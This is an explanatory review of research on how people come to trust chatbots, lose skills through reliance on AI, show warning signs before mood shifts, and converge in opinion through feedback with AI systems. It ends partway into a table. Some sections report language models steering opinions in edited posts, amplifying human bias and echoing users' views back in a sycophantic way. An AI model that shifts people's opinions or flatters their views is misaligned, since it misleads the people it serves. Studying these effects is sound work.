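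The aid's failures changed participants' trust more than its successes did. The result of the task also affected trust, even though it depended partly on the participant. A failure of the aid lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, and a success raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. People therefore judge a system partly by whether they needed its help and how the task turned out. Users may lose little trust in a chatbot after a mistake if they ignored it.

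When trust is already high, it can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even if people give both the same weight, because it has little room to rise. In the example above, at a trust of 0.86, a success adds 0.01, while a failure with the same weight subtracts 0.06. Guo and Yang account for this by estimating separate weights for successes and failures for each person. They used data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones with imperfect threat detection, and for most of them failures weighed more.

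Guo and Yang's model also predicted trust fairly accurately. For each person, it received the drones' record, the first ten trust reports and every tenth report after that, and it predicted the remaining reports with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. A modified version of Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101. But the predictions may be accurate simply because trust changes slowly, and Guo and Yang did not compare them with the assumption that trust stays where the person last reported it. The model also fitted badly for one group whose trust swung widely and for four people who reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the drones did.

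The 100 trials took about an hour in total, so the experiment covers a much shorter period than most people's use of a chatbot. The model also assumes that the system never improves and that people find out immediately whether it succeeded.

### Errors that nobody notices

Chatbot users often don't find out when an answer is wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, but its user notices only one in five of its errors and counts the rest as successes. The chatbot then seems to this user to be right 98% of the time, and by the formula above, the user's trust settles at 0.91 instead of 0.64.

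Experiments with language models suggest that feedback affects how much people rely on them. In two experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received no feedback on the correct answers and did not significantly adjust their reliance to how good the models were. They tended to follow a model over their own belief unless they were already very confident. Only feedback about the model's failures reduced their reliance.

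Participants relied heavily on the models from the start, including people who had never used one before, and their reliance showed little sign of growing from trial to trial. This counts against the idea that people have to come to trust a chatbot before it can mislead them, at least over the length of an experiment. In *Tailored to you*, by contrast, people's opinion of a chatbot's competence rose over successive sessions. The two results are compatible, since one concerns behaviour and the other an attitude. People in the second study also disclosed more about themselves as they felt closer to the chatbot, but the study could not establish whether closeness led to disclosure or the reverse.

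Experts may come to trust a system even when they notice its errors. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) mentions a field study in which logistics professionals trusted an AI system more over time although they recognised its imperfections. This growing trust can be sensible if the system still helps them. But the paper points out that studies of this kind examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still do the work alone.

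### A loop between reliance and skill

Someone who hands over a task to an AI system practises it less. If their skill declines as a result, they have more reason to hand it over again, so reliance and skill loss reinforce each other.

The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much each change affects the next. Suppose that handing over an extra 10% of one's work eventually lowers a skill score by 10 points, and that losing 10 points of skill leads a person to hand over another 5%. If a better chatbot leads the person to hand over an extra 10%, their skill falls by 10 points, they hand over another 5%, their skill falls by another 5 points, and so on in ever smaller steps. Eventually they hand over an extra 20% of their work and lose 20 points of skill, twice what they would have lost without the loop. If losing 10 points of skill led them to hand over another 10% or more, the process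 would continue until they handed over everything.

Some evidence supports the separate links. Al-Refai and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who let technology handle complex tasks gradually lost accuracy and confidence in doing them alone. In the experiments with the simulated plant, operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on their trust in the automation combined with their confidence in themselves. But confidence doesn't always match skill, and people who don't notice that they are getting worse may not rely on the system any more than before, though they also have no reason to start practising again. Lost skill could strengthen the loop in another way, because a less skilled user notices fewer of the system's errors and so has less reason to lose trust in it.

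To test the whole loop, researchers would have to measure reliance and unaided skill repeatedly in the same people. The two best-known studies of AI and skill each test part of the loop.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors performed without this help after getting used to it.

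Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, they used AI in some examinations and not in others, assigned at random by date. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before and three months after the introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

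| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

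Random assignment determined which of the later examinations used AI, but not when the centres introduced it, so other changes at the time could explain the fall. The most obvious is workload. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for patients from the waiting list, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The patients may have differed too. The reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment could not fully account for this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly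 affect detection.

The last row of the table also gives some reason for doubt, because detection with AI was lower than unaided detection had been before AI was introduced, though not significantly so after adjustment. A heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas would lower later detection rates both with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill would mainly lower the rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI has looked good in randomised trials partly because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it.

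Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. A more ordinary result tends to follow an unusually high one even if nothing has changed (*regression to the mean*).

If AI did cause the decline, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason, because the doctors still performed 648 unaided examinations in the second period. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and thinks they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less focused and motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when AI helped with the search. A lapse in attention would still harm patients, but doctors could probably reverse it faster than a loss of skill.

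### What happened after AI was removed

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, tested whether such a loss lasts. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

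| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after removal than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's adjusted figure was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. The studies also counted different growths.

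Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to the system, they would not have come to rely on it much. The less experienced doctors did benefit from AI, but their final phase came on average 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

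A randomised trial could better show whether using AI makes doctors worse at detection without it. Some doctors would get AI at once and others a year later, and all of them would regularly work without it. Workload and changes in the patients would affect both groups, so a fall in unaided detection only among doctors with AI would suggest that using it caused the decline.

### A mathematics test without the chatbot

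The school experiment by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, did use random assignment. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second with a version that gave hints but did not reveal the answer, and a third without AI. Then all of them took a test alone. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the group without AI:

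| | Practice problems solved | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Practice results were therefore a poor guide to learning. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues explain that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and did worse once they had to work alone. The difference between the two chatbots fits this explanation, since students whose chatbot gave hints still had to find the answers themselves.

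Other explanations could account for part of the gap. The chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, so students may have learned wrong methods from it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, and overconfident students may revise less or take less care in a test. Students who had practised with AI also had to adjust to working without it, unlike the control group. A second unaided test some weeks later would show whether that disadvantage lasts.

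The experiment measured a failure to learn new material, whereas the colonoscopy study concerned skills that people already had. A student who never learns to solve an equation cannot recover the skill by giving up the chatbot. The students had only four sessions, too few to show whether the gap would grow over a school year or whether they would learn to use the chatbot better.

### Can design protect skill?

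Bastani and colleagues' results are good evidence that hints can prevent most of the harm from ready answers, but not that hints improve learning. Students with the hint version did no better on the test than those without AI.

AI can also give people more practice. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a study in which students who used practice questions written by AI got higher final exam marks than those who did not. In another study, students exposed to such questions retained 89% of the material, compared with 73% for other students. The second result is a correlation, so differences in diligence between the two groups may explain part of it.

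Another option is to delay the answer until users have tried the task themselves. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that cognitive forcing may reduce over-reliance but takes more effort. Users may therefore switch to a product that answers at once. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* adds that most tests of such designs last a single session, so they cannot show whether people keep their skills over months.

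Occasional work without AI may not be enough to preserve skill either. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and if AI caused their decline, those examinations did not prevent it.

A longer trial could randomly assign trainees in a profession to an AI that gives immediate answers, delayed answers or hints, and test their unaided work every month. In the last month, all the trainees would work without AI. If the group with immediate answers quickly caught up, that would mean its members had mainly stopped paying attention. If the group stayed behind, that would mean they had lost skills or never acquired them, and would need training.

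## Statistical warning signs of an abrupt change

In the belief model by Ghosh and colleagues, a slight leaning fades more slowly as the chatbot's feedback approaches the tipping point. This is an example of *critical slowing down*, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances, as happens with many tipping points. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* illustrates it with hopelessness, which normally soon fades but lingers in a person close to a tipping point. If researchers could detect the slower recovery in time, they might be able to warn people before an abrupt change.

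### What slower recovery does to the data

Let *x* be the distance of someone's hopelessness from its usual level, and suppose that it shrinks at rate *k*:

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*

After one day, a share e^(−*k*) of the original disturbance is left. Meanwhile, new events add a random amount *ε* with variance *σ*², so

*x*ₜ₊₁ = e^(−*k*) × *x*ₜ + *ε*ₜ₊₁

The correlation between successive measurements, called *autocorrelation*, is then e^(−*k*). If the variance *V* is the same every day, it must satisfy *V* = e^(−2*k*)*V* + *σ*², which gives

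*V* = *σ*² / (1 − e^(−2*k*))

| Recovery rate *k* (per day) | Days until half a disturbance has faded | Autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of *σ*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5.5 |

As recovery slows, each day's score resembles the previous day's more closely, and the scores vary more around their usual level. Psychologists call these two trends *early warning signals*. Rising variance is the less specific signal, because it also occurs when a person's life becomes more eventful (a larger *σ*²), even if they recover as fast as before.

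### From a series of scores to an alarm

Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, looked for these signals in 20 patients who rated their moods and symptoms five times a day for about four months. With chatbot conversations, a similar procedure would be:

1. Score each conversation for a construct such as hopelessness, and average the scores by day. Days without a conversation stay empty, so that the series follows calendar time.
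2. Remove slow trends. If hopelessness rises steadily, neighbouring scores resemble each other simply because they lie on the same slope.
3. Calculate the autocorrelation and variance within a moving window. Bos and colleagues used two weeks, or 70 ratings, and moved the window forward one rating at a time.
4. Test whether the signals are rising. Bos and colleagues used *Kendall's tau*, which compares every pair of windows. It is 1 if the later window always has the higher value and 0 if higher and lower are equally common.
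5. Raise an alarm if the rise exceeds a threshold set in advance.

In one of the patients, a 27-year-old woman, the autocorrelation of feeling "extremely well" rose before both a manic episode (tau = 0.54) and a depressive one (tau = 0.68). A tau of 0.54 means that the later window had the higher autocorrelation in 77% of pairs of windows. Chance alone can produce a smooth rise like this, because neighbouring windows share 69 of their 70 ratings. Bos and colleagues corrected for this overlap and for the number of moods they tested.

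The second step, removing trends, is the most delicate. When recovery slows, fluctuations last longer and begin to look like trends, so a method that removes trends too thoroughly also removes the warning sign. Bos and colleagues tried two methods and found that which moods showed a warning often depended on the method.

### The evidence from mental health

In *Critical slowing down as early warning*, Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014) concluded that mood may have alternative stable states separated by tipping points. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the team measured cheerfulness, contentedness, anxiety and sadness. People who recovered more slowly from negative emotions were more likely to become more depressed later.

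The study compared people with one another, so it has the same problem as the typing example. Someone whose bad moods always linger may be prone to depression without being near a tipping point. Two critics objected that the idea still needed empirical proof, and Wichers, Borsboom and colleagues (2014) answered in *Reply to Bos and De Jonge* that comparisons between people did provide first support. That is fair, but warning an individual depends on signals that rise within that person before a change.

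Wichers and Groot (2016), in *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression*, studied a 57-year-old man with a history of depression as he gradually came off an antidepressant. He rated his moods up to ten times a day for 239 days, 1,474 times in all. Neither he nor the researchers knew when the dose was falling. His depressive symptoms jumped around day 127, about a month after the last dose. The autocorrelation and variance of his mood ratings, calculated in 30-day windows, had risen before the jump.

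The theory predicts this pattern, and the case suits the theory because gradually reducing a drug could slowly weaken a stable mood. But withdrawal might also have made his moods more variable without any tipping point, and the study did not compare him with people who stopped the drug and stayed well. *Testing for the Presence of Correlation Changes in a Multivariate Time Series* later analysed the same man's data with another method, so it does not add evidence from a second patient.

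Bos and colleagues studied more cases, with 11 of their 20 patients going through a total of 15 abrupt changes, seven towards mania and eight towards depression. Before each change, at least one of the 17 moods and symptoms showed a warning signal, but with two possible signals for each, this could easily happen by chance. On average, autocorrelation rose in 5.6 moods and symptoms before a manic change and 4.5 before a depressive one, but it also rose in 4.3 in patients who had no abrupt change. Patients who had two changes often showed different signals each time.

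A rise in autocorrelation increased the probability of a depressive change from 36% to 46% on average, and of a manic change from 32% to 48%. The absence of a rise barely lowered the probability. These patients were at unusually high risk, since they all had at least two episodes in the year before the study. If 1% of a chatbot's users were about to become depressed, evidence of the same strength would raise the probability for a flagged user only to about 1.5%.

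*Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine studies that looked for rising signals within individuals. Four provide comparable figures for autocorrelation in a moving window. The ranges come from different analysis settings.

| Participants | Ratings | Abrupt changes | Changes preceded by a warning | False alarms among people without a change |
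| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 122 young adults at risk of mental illness | One a day for 183 days | 26 | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder (Bos and colleagues) | Five a day for 122 days | 15 | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| 43 adults who had recovered from depression | Five a day for 122 days | 19 | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| 41 adults with depression, watched for sudden improvement | Five a day for 122 days | 9 | 44% | 27% |

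Among the young adults, warnings were as common when no change followed as when one did, so they didn't help predict a change. The results were best for people who had recovered from depression. They may have started from a stable state, as the theory requires, whereas the moods of many bipolar patients were never stable. But in another study of recovered patients, none of the 22 relapses came with a warning. That study collected ratings on only three days a week, and Helmich and colleagues think the gaps impaired the analysis.

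All of these studies looked for signals after the data were complete. A live system would have to test each person repeatedly, whether or not a change was coming, which would produce more false alarms. It would also need a rule for how long before a change a warning may come. *Early warning signals in psychopathology* suggests that signals may appear only several weeks before a shift in depression but a year before one in interpersonal sensitivity. An alarm would also not show whether the coming change was good or bad, because *A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy* reports that symptoms fluctuated more before both sudden improvements and sudden setbacks.

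### Changes that come without warning

Some abrupt changes happen without a tipping point. Helmich and colleagues give the example of a bereavement, which can push a person into depression even if their healthy state was as stable as ever. A person's usual mood can also worsen gradually without becoming less stable.

At other times there is a tipping point, but the person reaches it too quickly for recovery to slow down measurably. This can happen when a patient stops a drug all at once. The overnight removal of erotic roleplay from Replika was similarly sudden, so even perfect monitoring of its users might have shown no warning the day before. Recovery does not slow down at all before some kinds of tipping point.

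Researchers may also be measuring the wrong variable. Before a depression, one person may recover more slowly from sadness, and another from anxiety or irritability. The method has a longer history in ecology, but Helmich and colleagues cite an analysis of 126 ecosystems in which signals appeared before only 13% of the transitions.

These exceptions make the theory hard to refute. Its defenders can explain a change that came without warning by saying that it did not involve the right kind of tipping point, and a warning that no change followed by saying that the person came close to a tipping point and recovered. Helmich and colleagues therefore want independent evidence that a tipping point exists. One sign would be scores that cluster around two separate levels. Another is *hysteresis*, in which a change persists after its cause is reversed. For example, if a user became dependent on a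 chatbot as it grew more flattering, hysteresis would mean that the user stayed dependent even after the flattery returned to its earlier level.

### Detecting a change that has begun

A simpler method is to watch for a change in the average. A *cumulative sum* adds up how far a person's scores exceed their usual level:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *d*)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's score in standard deviations above the usual level, and *d* is an allowance for ordinary fluctuations. The sum never falls below zero, so a good month cannot offset a bad week that follows it. Suppose *d* is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 5. If hopelessness rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum grows by an average of 0.5 a day and triggers the alarm after about ten days. If nothing changes and the daily scores are independent, a false alarm occurs about once every two and a half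 years. Moods carry over from day to day, which makes false alarms more frequent unless researchers raise the threshold.

A cumulative sum detects a change only once the average has moved, whereas critical slowing down should be visible earlier. But a cumulative sum also detects gradual changes and works without a tipping point. The first movement in the average may still come early enough to be a useful warning, because many people feel restless or worry more before the main symptoms of depression appear.

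Helmich and colleagues recommend a moving average that gives recent scores more weight, a method closely related to the cumulative sum. An alarm goes off when this average leaves the range that was normal for the person during a stable period. In a retrospective analysis, an alarm preceded 45–82% of changes towards depression, while 11–42% of people who stayed well also had one. These results look better than those for critical slowing down, which were also retrospective. The method requires several weeks or months of data from a stable period, which someone who turns to a chatbot in the middle of a crisis cannot provide.

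### How often and for how long

To detect slower recovery, researchers have to measure people before they have recovered. Suppose the recovery rate *k* falls from 1 to 0.5 per day. With daily measurements, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61. With weekly measurements, it rises only from 0.001 to 0.03, which is too small a change to notice.

The window also has to contain enough measurements. When the true autocorrelation is 0.37, an estimate from 70 measurements has a typical error of about 0.11. With 14 measurements, the error is 0.25, as large as the rise from 0.37 to 0.61. Someone who opens a chatbot twice a week would need 35 weeks to produce 70 conversations, and the change might be over by then.

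A study must also last long enough to include some abrupt changes. Even among their high-risk patients, Bos and colleagues recorded only eight changes towards depression in four months, so one warning more or less would have altered the detection rate by 12.5 percentage points. Few people will answer five surveys a day for much longer than four months. Phones and watches can record activity or heart rate with less effort, but Helmich and colleagues report that the first attempts to find warning signals in such data did no better.

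They also suggest measuring recovery directly. Researchers could, for instance, show people a short sad film every week and ask them to rate their mood until it returned to normal. If recovery took longer each week, that would be more direct evidence of slowing down than a rise in autocorrelation, and would require far fewer ratings.

### Applying the method to chatbot conversations

Mitchell and colleagues propose using differential equations to estimate how fast a user's behaviour is changing and to look for *inflection points*, where the change switches between speeding up and slowing down. They specify no warning signal, alarm threshold or lead time, and report no test of the idea. An inflection point is also different from a tipping point. A user's dependence might follow a smooth S-shaped curve with no tipping point, and the inflection point of such a curve often comes when about half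 of the change has already happened.

The weak results in psychiatry came from people who answered the same questions at regular times. Chatbot conversations are less regular, and users may come back mainly when they are upset. A change to the chatbot could also raise autocorrelation in thousands of users at once, even if none of them were recovering more slowly. For example, adding memory makes a conversation more likely to return to the previous day's worries.

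Changes in the quality of the scores can have the same effect. If a user's true scores have an autocorrelation of 0.6 but half the variance in the measured scores is random error, the measured autocorrelation is 0.3. If the user then starts writing longer messages, which are easier to score, the error might fall to a fifth of the variance. The measured autocorrelation would then rise to 0.48 without any change in the user's mood.

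To test the proposal fairly, researchers would have to define an abrupt change and choose the signal and alarm threshold in advance. They should identify the changes with questionnaires or clinical interviews, because a change in writing style could affect both the signal and an outcome measured from the same text. They would then monitor new users live, including many who never have an abrupt change, and run a cumulative sum on the same scores. If critical slowing down gave no earlier or more accurate warnings than the cumulative sum, companies would have no reason to prefer it.

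## Effects on groups and whole populations

A company could follow each of its users closely and still misjudge what its chatbot does to society. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the term *emergent behaviour* for behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and can't be deduced from the parts alone. The paper adds that a good effect on each part need not be good for the whole.

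Chatbots can affect groups and whole populations for three reasons. First, their users influence people who have never used one. Second, many people consult the same system, so its errors do not cancel out as the errors of a thousand separate advisers might. Third, companies train new versions partly on what people write, so a system's influence on its users can shape later versions.

### A simple opinion model

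Give each user an opinion *x* between 0 and 100, and let it move 5% of the way towards the system's view *s* every week:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.95*x*ₜ + 0.05*s*

If *s* never changes, a user's distance from it shrinks to 95% of its previous size each week. Half the distance is gone when 0.95^*t* = 0.5, which gives

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 weeks

Now let the company retrain the system every week on the users' average opinion. Opinions above and below the average move towards it in proportion to their distance, so the average itself stays where it is. The spread of opinions still shrinks by 5% a week and halves in the same 13.5 weeks. With three users who start at 20, 40 and 90:

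| | Start | After 13.5 weeks | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System's view fixed at 80 | 20, 40, 90 (average 50) | 50, 60, 85 (average 65) | 76, 77, 81 (average 78) |
| System retrained on the average | 20, 40, 90 (average 50) | 35, 45, 70 (average 50) | 48, 49, 53 (average 50) |

A poll that reported only the average would show no change in the second case, so researchers also have to measure the spread. None of these users moves more than three points in any week, and a survey of one person could easily miss a change that small.

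The 5% is invented, and the model leaves out everything else that shapes an opinion, including the user's own convictions. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses a version for writing style in which each writer is drawn both to the chatbot's style and to their own preferred style. If the chatbot's style has weight *c*, the differences between writers settle at 1 − *c* times the differences between their preferred styles. With *c* = 0.6, 40% of the variety remains. This is true whether the chatbot stays fixed or learns from all the writers, because retraining changes the style the group settles around but not the differences between its members.

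Personalised chatbots preserve more variety. If a share *ρ* of the new material in each update comes from the writer's own text and the rest from everyone's, the fraction of variety that survives is (1 − *c*)/(1 − *ρc*). For *c* = 0.6 and *ρ* = 0.5, that is 57%, and for *ρ* = 1 all of it survives. But a chatbot that learns only from one person mostly repeats that person's habits back to them, which would be a form of sycophancy if it did the same with opinions.

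Thejaswi and colleagues also model why writers conform. Standard language is easier to read, so each writer gains by adopting it, but this leaves everyone else with less variety to stand out against. Writers who each make the best choice for themselves therefore conform more than is best for the group. This result assumes that people value being distinct. If they don't, convergence is just useful standardisation. The paper contains proofs and simulations, but nobody has yet estimated *c* or *ρ* from real writing.

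### The lock-in hypothesis

People who have converged on an opinion may still change it when they learn something new. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that feedback between users and AI can also make people so confident in a false belief that new evidence hardly affects it.

In their model, a group of users tries to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each user takes a noisy measurement and tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result. Users treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice and report more confidence to the AI, which broadcasts it back to them.

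Let *a* be the weight that the AI gives each user's reported confidence, and *b* the weight that each user gives the AI's. With *n* users, one unit of confidence that the AI broadcasts comes back to it as

*n* × *a* × *b*

units. If this is less than 1, the echo fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially while measurements arrive at a steady rate, so errors from the early rounds are never corrected. With 100 users, *a* = *b* = 0.1 is exactly at this tipping point.

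Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition. With 100 million users it would seem to hold almost automatically, but only if the AI treats every user as a separate source. If it gave all of them together the weight of one adviser, *n* would cancel out, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Under the theorem, the group never reaches exactly the right answer, but the locked-in belief could be nearly right because the early errors of many independent users mostly cancel. A large error is more likely when people start with the same misconception, a case the model leaves out.

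The team also ran a simulation in which a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the authority summarised all the opinions and the people revised their own. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one extreme. For example, opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg averaged near 0.5 at first, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended around 0.9.

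Averaging alone cannot produce that shift, so something else must have pushed the group, and the language model's own biases are an obvious candidate. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of language models usually reach a consensus that depends little on their starting opinions and appears to depend instead on the subject and the model's biases. The simulation's results may therefore reflect GPT-4.1-Nano's behavior more than people's.

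Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older versions of ChatGPT through a third-party website. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. They counted diversity as high if two concepts picked at random tended to be far apart in the tree. If the feedback loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and it should fall faster whenever a newly trained version replaces an old one.

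Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity worsened after all three version changes, but four of the five alternative measures did not confirm this for one of the changes. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed towards less diversity after updates, and two were statistically significant.

Three dates are a small sample, and something else may have changed around the same times. A new version may also suit different tasks and so attract different questions. More importantly, the measure records what people write about, not what they believe. How often someone asks about abortion, for example, doesn't show whether their view of it has changed. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are unsure why diversity fell. They suggest that companies run randomised experiments on their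 own users. Keeping a random group on the old version at each update would show whether the update was responsible for any fall in diversity, though measuring users' beliefs would still require a separate survey.

### Bias that passes from people to AI and back

In the opinion model, a retrained system learns the users' average exactly. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that a system can exaggerate it. Their first experiment had three stages:

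1. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.
3. Fifty other people did the task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Before they met the network, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last block of trials, they did so 61% of the time.

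People in the third stage always answered before they saw the network's judgement of that array, so they had learned its bias rather than simply copying it. When people took the network's place in the second stage, the bias did not grow significantly at any point. Participants' beliefs about the network explained part of the difference. When the researchers told them that the network was another person, they answered "more sad" 55% of the time in the last block instead of 61%.

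The network exaggerated people's bias because their answers were inconsistent. When a network cannot predict individual answers, it can improve its score by choosing the more common answer more often. The network had a bias of 3% when it was trained on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", but it called every array sad when it was trained on random answers with the same slight bias.

In one experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. They thought this algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both influenced them equally. Users' own reports are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot has changed their judgement.

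Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures it produced of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants chose White men as the most likely financial managers more often than before, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

These experiments were short, and the researchers did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had biased, so they tested only one round of the feedback loop. The opinion model gives an idea of what further rounds could do. The network amplified a 3-point lean fivefold, to 15 points. If a system retrained weekly amplified leans by as much, the average opinion's distance from the middle would grow by a factor of 0.95 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 a week and double in about four weeks, while users also came to agree with one another. The fivefold amplification could not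 last long, because opinions would soon approach the end of the scale. It would also be smaller if the company trained on more consistent data.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Vocabulary is one of the easiest things to track across a population. Thejaswi and colleagues cite several studies in which words typical of language models became more common in scientific articles. Chatbots may have written part of those articles, so speech is more informative about changes in people's own language. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues analysed about 280,000 talks and presentations from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. Words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", became more frequent after its release.

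Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot drafted, not using words from their own vocabulary. Unscripted conversation would be a better test. The change is also one of style, and people can say "delve" without thinking more alike. But the study illustrates a problem for trials that compare users with non-users. If people pick up a chatbot's words from colleagues, both groups will change and the trial will show little difference between them.

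### Reaching people who do not use AI

Opinions can spread in the same way. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, mostly in similar directions. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, made posts more favourable towards feminism and abortion and less favourable towards atheism.

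The team then built this bias into a network model. Each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view, with weight *w*, and the opinions their contacts seem to hold. Say that the average opinion is 40 out of 100 and that AI editing moves every post 10% of the way towards 60. One round of editing shifts the average post by 2 points. Readers then partly adopt the shifted opinions and write new posts, which the AI shifts again. If all contacts influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually moves by

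2 × (1 − *w*) / (*w* + 0.1 × (1 − *w*))

points. With *w* = 0.3, this is 3.8 points, nearly twice the effect of a single round. In simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with 60% of people using AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. By the simple formula, a factor that large is possible only if people give their original view a weight of about a tenth or less. The simulations also assume that readers take an edited post as the writer's own opinion. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

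A platform may be able to cause such a shift by adding one sentence to a language model's instructions. On X, the model Grok explains users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the published instructions for this feature to 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the post's position 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion than when it defended abortion rights. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer significant.

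### Randomising whole groups

Spillover biases ordinary trials because they assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Imagine a school in which researchers give a random half of the students a companion chatbot. Each student who has it cancels four hours a week with friends. The friend loses those hours too, and is equally likely to be in either group. If no two friends cancel the same hour, the losses are:

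| | Hours the student cancels | Hours friends cancel | Total lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
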